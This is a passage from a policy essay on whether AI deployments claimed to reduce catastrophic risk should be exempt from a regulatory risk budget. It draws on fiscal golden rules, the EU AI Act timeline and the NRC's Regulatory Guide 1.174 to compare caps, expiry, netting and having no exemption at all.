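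Nobody yet knows how well this will work. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for hiring and similar uses until December 2027. The negotiators kept registration for exempt systems, which the European Commission had proposed abolishing. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on how to classify systems. Companies could have used these guidelines, because many systems are hard to classify. When the appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, tried to classify 106 business uses of AI under a draft of the Act in 2023, it couldn't settle 40% of them.

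A "risk-reducing" label would leave more room for judgment than either law does. An inspector can watch a recruiter at work to see how much weight a score gets, or check whether a system does only a narrow task. Both tests concern what a system does inside one organisation, but a claim to reduce catastrophic risk also depends on what people outside that organisation would have done without the system.

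### Protective uses that are easier to check

Some AI deployments may nevertheless be easier to verify than a government's investment budget. For example, a system might search one hospital's software for flaws, run on the hospital's own computers and record every action. An inspector can confirm that a flaw existed, that the repair closed it and that the program still works, and can check who had access to the findings. Most auditors could not establish as much about New York City's job training or the effect of a Brazilian tax break.

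Investment can also be hard to classify. Standard definitions reduce disputes but don't end them. British statisticians took more than two years to settle how to count road repairs, even though the roads were easy to observe and everyone involved used the same unit. Accountants were still arguing over who owned privately financed hospitals years after the hospitals opened.

Verification is also easier because there are few leading developers. Stelling and colleagues found only 12 companies with published safety policies for advanced AI, whereas a national statistical office has to cover thousands of public bodies. A regulator could station inspectors at every leading developer and have them follow the same systems for years. These inspectors would know the companies' data better than an outsider who arrives after a dispute has begun.

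This advantage is smaller than one would expect from the number of companies. METR had access to Anthropic's data for 11 weeks and still ended with wide uncertainty about one question at one company. A single developer may also supply thousands of customers who each use a model for a different purpose. And anyone can run a model that its developer has published for download, so a regulator who watches only the developers will miss many uses.

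Verifying a repair also doesn't show how much catastrophic risk it removed. Protective uses are easiest to measure in software security, but Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the core threats in its August report because it judged them not catastrophic enough on their own. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake. If Anthropic is right, repairing ordinary software flaws removes little catastrophic risk, and developers have little claim to an exemption for it. Even if Mowshowitz is right, the regulator still has to estimate how much catastrophic risk a given number of repairs removes, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

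## Could an exemption for risk-reducing AI be designed to resist relabelling?

Because the benefit of a protective AI deployment is so hard to verify, an exemption would have to limit the damage when some of the deployments it covers protect nobody. Governments have tried several ways to limit exemptions for investment, and each has a counterpart for AI.

Some of the design choices are procedural. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written to advise a Californian working group on AI policy, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) pointed out that exemption processes can differ in what evidence they require, who decides, how much discretion the decision-maker has, how fast the decision comes and how long the exemption lasts.

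### A closed list

In *A Targeted Golden Rule for Public Investments*, Blesse, Dorn and Lay (2023) favour a narrow definition of investment. Germany put a list of qualifying items into law in 1990.

An AI regulator could define exempt uses by features an inspector can observe. For example, it could exempt systems that search an organisation's own software at its request, run on computers without internet access and report their findings only to that organisation. "Defensive cybersecurity" would be a poor definition because it describes a purpose.

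Safety research is harder to define. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require AI companies to use a set share of their computing power for outside customers and another for "(ideally transparent) safety research". Such a quota would give companies the same reason as an exemption to relabel other work as safety research.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. If the government required 10% for safety, the laboratory could comply by relabelling a tenth of its capability research as safety research. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.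 Legitimate safety research can also make AI more capable, so even an honest label wouldn't show that the work reduces risk.

The think tank IFP proposes favouring a broader class of activities. If automated AI research passed a risk threshold, companies would get incentives to move resources into wider use of AI, or into research that makes the automation safer, including by "boosting societal resilience". A company could classify much of its ordinary work as boosting resilience.

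A closed list also goes out of date. Weil and colleagues think updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They recommend that legislators schedule regular reviews, name a competent body to revise definitions, and write a purpose clause that limits what that body may add. But the clause can't bind the legislature that wrote it, and in Brazil it was Congress that added tax breaks to a deduction meant for investment.

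### An outside classifier

In Britain, statisticians decide what counts as investment, so a Chancellor can't do it alone. For AI, the equivalent would be a regulator or accredited assessor that approves each claim to the exemption before deployment and publishes its reasons.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists the independence of outside assessors as an unsolved problem, because they can become dependent on the companies or captured by them. An assessor that a developer hires may hope to be hired again, and one that the developer admits as a favour may hope to be readmitted. A regulator could reduce both pressures by choosing the assessor itself and charging the developer a fixed fee. The assessor would still need enough access to do the job, and the review also lists as unsolved the problem of giving outsiders deep access without leaking trade secrets or dangerous information.

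Even a fully independent classifier can only apply the existing definition, and state law allowed New York City to include running costs in its capital budget.

### A cap on the class and a limit on the total

A cap limits how much the exempt class can hold. Brazil had one until Congress removed it. Blesse and colleagues would let governments borrow for net investment only up to a set amount and require them to fund the rest from revenue. They expect a cap to make governments choose projects more carefully, but also expect politicians to treat it as a reference point for how much they may borrow. A cap on exempt AI deployments could likewise become a target, with developers looking for deployments to label protective until they reached it.

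The cap would have to be set in units of gross risk rather than deployments, because a developer could bundle many uses into one "deployment". It would also have to cover all developers together. If each developer had its own cap of 3 units, ten developers could add 30, and a developer that had used up its 3 could found a subsidiary to get another 3.

A second limit can count everything, exempt or not. Britain's golden rule came with a debt limit of 40% of national income, and Blesse and colleagues want investment to count towards limits on both the deficit and debt. An AI regulator might allow 10 units of gross risk from ordinary deployments and 12 from all deployments. This is more flexible than a separate cap on protective deployments, because they could use any room that ordinary ones left. If ordinary deployments added only 7 units, protective ones could add 5.

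New York City's debt limits did little good because they had their own exemptions, so a second AI limit would need to have none. The second limit would also be less independent of the first than a debt limit is in public finance. A government that mislabels wages as investment still has to sell bonds that anyone can count, but if a developer underestimates a deployment's gross risk, that risk will look smaller under both limits.

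### Expiry and later correction

An exemption could lapse after a year unless the developer showed that the deployment still removed more risk than it added. That would address the problem with the flaw-finding system described earlier, whose benefit shrank each year as the easy flaws ran out.

However, renewal can become routine, as it did with the special laws that let Japan sell deficit bonds. A regulator would find it awkward to withdraw a system that hundreds of hospitals relied on. An expiry date also has no effect on a model that its developer has published for download.

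The evidence required to renew an exemption also matters. Weil and colleagues mention the possibility of exempting a model from some requirements if it has not materially contributed to a particular risk after months of deployment. That test could work for frequent harms such as fraud, but for catastrophes it would exempt nearly every model, because nearly every deployment gets through its first months without one.

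If an exempted system removes less risk than promised, the regulator could correct for this later by reducing the developer's risk budget, much as relabelled spending under a golden rule is gradually charged to the current budget through depreciation. For example, a developer might get an exemption for a system that adds 1 unit of risk and is supposed to remove 2. If it removes only 0.5, it has added 0.5 units of net risk that nobody counted, and the regulator could take 0.5 units off the developer's budget for the following year.

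That deduction would deter exaggeration only if the regulator caught every case. If it caught one in five, a developer would lose on average a tenth of a unit for every half unit it gained, and the regulator would have to deduct 2.5 units for each case it caught to remove the advantage. A developer about to close or be sold might not care about next year's budget.

The regulator would also need measurable indicators. Campos and colleagues recommend pairing indicators of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, with indicators of how well the safeguards work. For a protective system, the regulator could add an indicator of benefit, such as the share of reported flaws that owners repair within 60 days, and end the exemption if that share fell below an agreed level. A developer could meet the target by reporting mostly trivial flaws that are quick to repair, so the regulator would have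 to weight repairs by severity.

### How the nuclear regulator nets risks

Under netting, the regulator credits a deployment with whatever risk it removes, so no one has to decide whether it belongs to an exempt class. Risk managers in other fields already accept this idea. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they call a risk "globally at least equivalent" if reductions elsewhere are at least as large. But the review finds that AI developers mostly decide on one risk at a time and seldom explain how they would combine risks.

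The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a detailed procedure for this in its Regulatory Guide 1.174. The NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* dates the first version to 1998 and, as of February 2026, lists the 2018 revision as the latest. That revision, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), applies when an operator wants to change a part of a plant's design or operation that its licence depends on.

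The operator calculates how the change affects the frequency of core damage (a severe accident in the reactor itself) and of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures such as evacuation can take effect. A change that clearly lowers both frequencies passes this part of the review. The following table shows how the NRC treats increases, measured per reactor per year.

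| Size of increase | Core damage | Large early release | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Below 10^-6 | Below 10^-7 | Considered, normally without calculating the plant's total |
| Small | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | Considered only if the plant's total is below 10^-4 for core damage and 10^-5 for releases |
| Larger | Above 10^-5 | Above 10^-6 | Not normally considered |

An operator may combine several changes in one request and have the NRC judge their net effect against these thresholds. Suppose an operator wants to test a cooling pump less often, which would add 8 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, and to install a second pump, which would prevent 7.5. The net increase of 0.5 is very small. If the operator had requested only the reduced testing, it would have had to show that the plant's total was below 100 per million.

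The guide sets conditions to stop operators from abusing this. If any change in the package raises risk, the operator must quantify each change separately and address its uncertainty. The changes should be related, for instance by affecting the same system or the same kind of accident, although the NRC doesn't rule out unrelated ones. The package shouldn't make an already significant type of accident more likely or create a significant new one. An operator also may not use a lower risk from unlikely events, such as earthquakes, to offset a higher risk from relatively likely ones, such as a ruptured steam generator tube. An operator that later alters one part of the package must check whether the rest is still acceptable.

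The NRC also expects operators to track the cumulative effect of their changes, because a large increase in risk could be split into small ones. Ten changes that each add 0.9 accidents per million reactor-years would all count as very small, but together they would add 9.

The thresholds are deliberately approximate because the NRC wants room for judgment when it reviews a request. It is stricter when operators approve their own changes. They may not treat the guidelines as met if the numbers exceed them, and must ask the regulator for any exception. AI developers' current policies, by contrast, tend to leave the most discretion to the company that benefits. xAI's risk framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allows a model with a high risk of misuse in cyberattacks to be released to trusted parties "if it would empower defenders more than attackers". This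 nets the added risk against the reduced risk, but xAI makes that calculation itself and the clause sets no numerical threshold.

### Adapting the nuclear rules to AI

Several of these conditions would carry over to AI. A regulator could require separate estimates of the risk a deployment adds and the risk it removes, and give credit only where both concern the same route to harm. A developer could then count repairs to hospital software against the risk that attackers misuse the repair system, but not against the risk from a biology tool. The ban on trading likely events for unlikely ones would stop a developer from justifying a real increase in cyberattacks with a speculative reduction in the chance of a rogue AI.

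The regulator could also cap each deployment's credit at the risk that deployment adds. A system that adds 3 units of risk and removes 5 would then count as 0 instead of −2, and the developer couldn't use the difference to offset something dangerous. But the developer would also gain nothing from removing more than 3 units.

Copying the nuclear guide's treatment of risk reductions would be risky. The NRC generally accepts, without a detailed calculation, that a change lowers risk if the operator can explain why from an understanding of the plant. Engineers can usually tell whether a second pump makes a reactor safer. But whether an AI deployment lowers risk is disputed, so a regulator that accepted explanations in place of numbers would let developers relabel other deployments as risk-reducing.

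Reactor operators also have much better data. They have records of how often pumps and valves fail, an industry standard for risk models, and independent experts to review those models. The risk added and the risk removed also concern the same plant, whereas an AI system may add risk in one place and remove it in another. Even so, the NRC permits only small increases in risk. Its guide says a more generous system would be possible in theory, but the agency chose a restrictive one because of uncertainty and because new safety problems keep emerging, despite the industry's maturity. An AI regulator has more reason to be restrictive, since it has worse data and oversees a younger industry.

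One way to do that is to include uncertainty in the calculation of net risk. The NRC starts from average estimates and then checks whether the result holds under other reasonable assumptions. An AI regulator could start from the cautious end of each range. If a deployment adds between 2 and 4 units of risk and removes between 1 and 5, the middle estimates give a net risk of 0, but the highest figure for risk added and the lowest for risk removed give a net risk of 3. The developer could lower that figure by collecting better evidence, which it has no reason to do under a simple exemption once it has the label.

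When uncertainty is high, the NRC also expects operators to introduce changes slowly or in part, and to monitor equipment closely enough to notice deterioration before it endangers anyone. An AI developer could similarly start with a few hospitals and expand only if the repairs hold up.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a second way for operators to get an exemption from a regulation, and it expected to publish the final rule that December. Operators can already apply for one, but they must show special circumstances and no undue risk. NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), an August presentation, describes a new option that would not require special circumstances but would require the same level of safety as the original regulation. An AI regulator could likewise make it easy to apply for credit but demand stronger proof.

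### How many exempt deployments have to work

If a regulator does choose an exemption, the consequences depend on how many of the exempt deployments are genuine. Take a budget of 10 units, of which ordinary deployments use 9. Developers also run ten exempt deployments that each add 1 unit. A genuine one removes 2 units elsewhere, and the others remove nothing. If k of them are genuine, total risk is

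9 + 10 − 2k = 19 − 2k

At least five of the exempt deployments must be genuine to keep the total within 10. The next table also shows what happens if each genuine deployment removes only 1.2 units. The regulator's official count is 9 in every row because it excludes the exempt deployments.

| Genuine deployments out of ten | Total if each removes 2 | Total if each removes 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 19 |
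| 4 | 11 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 8 | 3 | 9.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 10 | −1 | 7 |

More generally, let each exempt deployment add a units, let a share p of them be genuine, and let each genuine one remove r units. The exempt class adds no net risk only if

p × r ≥ a

If a is 1 and r is 2, at least half the deployments must be genuine. If r is 1.2, the required share rises to 83%, so nine of the ten must be genuine. Eight would stay within the budget, but only because ordinary deployments left one unit unused. If r is less than a, the class adds risk even when every developer is honest.

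The condition is hard to meet, partly because the exemption changes who applies for it. If there are five genuine deployments and a total of 9, three more developers might relabel ordinary products that add 1 unit each. The total would rise to 12, but protection would not fall and the official count would not change.

Protective deployments can also duplicate each other's work. Two systems that search the same program may find the same flaws. Together they would then add 2 units of risk and remove 2, although each would have removed 2 by itself. A regulator that assessed them separately would credit the same repairs twice.

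A cap makes the outcome depend less on the share. If the regulator limits exempt deployments to 3 units of gross risk, the total can't exceed 9 + 3 = 12 even if all are useless. To guarantee a total of no more than 10, the regulator must also limit ordinary deployments to 7. If all three exempt deployments are then genuine, the total is only 4.

The guarantee relies on correct estimates of gross risk. If each exempt deployment really adds 2 units instead of 1, the worst case is 13. But the regulator no longer has to know how much risk the deployments remove, which is harder to estimate.

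Capping ordinary deployments at 7 units of risk and exempt ones at 3 leaves very little of the exemption. The regulator is in effect limiting total gross risk to 10 units and reserving 3 of them for protective uses. A developer that mislabels a product can take reserved units from a genuinely protective one, but it can't push the total above 10. This is close to the AI Futures Project's proposed minimum share for safety research, except that it reserves units of risk instead of computing power.

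### The price of strictness

The cap also keeps out useful deployments. If all ten in the example were genuine, admitting only three would forgo a net reduction of 7 units. Ordinary users would also lose some products, because developers would have to get from 9 units down to 7 by withdrawing products that add 2.

Careful review delays useful deployments even when it reaches the right answer. Suppose ten deployments await approval, and nine would each lower risk by 1 unit a year on balance while the tenth would raise it by 1. Together they would lower risk by 8 units a year, so a six-month review forfeits 4 units of protection. If the review blocks the harmful deployment, it prevents 1 unit of risk a year from then on and takes four years to make up for the delay. If only five of the ten would lower risk and the other five would raise it by the same amount, the delay forfeits no protection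 on balance, and blocking the harmful five prevents 5 units of risk a year. Long reviews are therefore most useful when the regulator has good reason to distrust the applicants.

Delay may be especially harmful early on. In Gan's model, knowledge from safety research lowers all later risk, so under his main assumptions a laboratory should do relatively more of it at the start. Spending more on safety early, at customers' expense, reduces the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%. These figures depend on his assumed scenario and aren't forecasts, but the reasoning applies to other protection that accumulates, such as repaired software.

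Delaying approval also carries risks. A hospital that can't get an approved system may turn to a foreign one with weaker safeguards, and attackers won't wait for the review to finish. Gan limits the delay of any new AI capability to 12 months, as a proxy for the risk that a competitor overtakes the regulated laboratory.

A regulator could set a deadline for its own decisions in the same way. If it missed the deadline, the deployment could start provisionally, with its gross risk counted against the cap. The developer would get a quick answer, and a slow decision couldn't push total risk above the cap. But the regulator shouldn't take a developer's word that a rival is about to release something worse, since nearly every developer could say so.

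### The case for having no exemption

A regulator could also count the gross risk of every deployment, whatever its purpose. Developers would then gain nothing by calling a product protective, and the regulator would have one uncertain quantity to estimate instead of two. Its inspectors could spend all their time on the risk that deployments add, which the regulator has to measure under any version of the budget.

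The main objection to a gross limit is that it crowds out protective deployments that earn little. Governments could address this by subsidizing them. In the earlier example, the hospital system earned $60 million from 3 units of risk, while the coding assistant could have earned $300 million from the same 3 units. The government would have to pay the developer the $240 million difference each year. That is expensive, but the price would be public, and the government could pay for each confirmed repair instead of for a promise. If the system proved useless, taxpayers would lose money but total risk would stay within the limit.

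If a legislature wants more protective deployments than the risk budget allows, it can raise the budget. Raising the limit from 10 to 12 units permits as much gross risk as keeping it at 10 and exempting 2 units, but legislators then have to defend the higher limit in public, whereas an exemption lets them advertise a limit of 10.

Uncertainty about the size of AI risk strengthens the argument. Weil and colleagues call safe harbours, which shield companies from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions, "a risky bet" while nobody knows how large the risks are and robust ways to reduce them are still missing. An exemption from a risk budget would be a similar bet. However, they recommend considering exemptions for small businesses and some startups, partly because a well-chosen exemption can settle arguments about where to set a threshold.

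A limit without exemptions would still block some deployments that lower risk, and public money wouldn't always arrive in time. Such a limit may also be politically fragile. Germany dropped its exemption for investment in 2009 and brought one back in 2025. A legislature facing a wave of AI-assisted attacks might within a few days exempt everything that developers called defensive, and define the exemption much less carefully than it would have in a quiet year.
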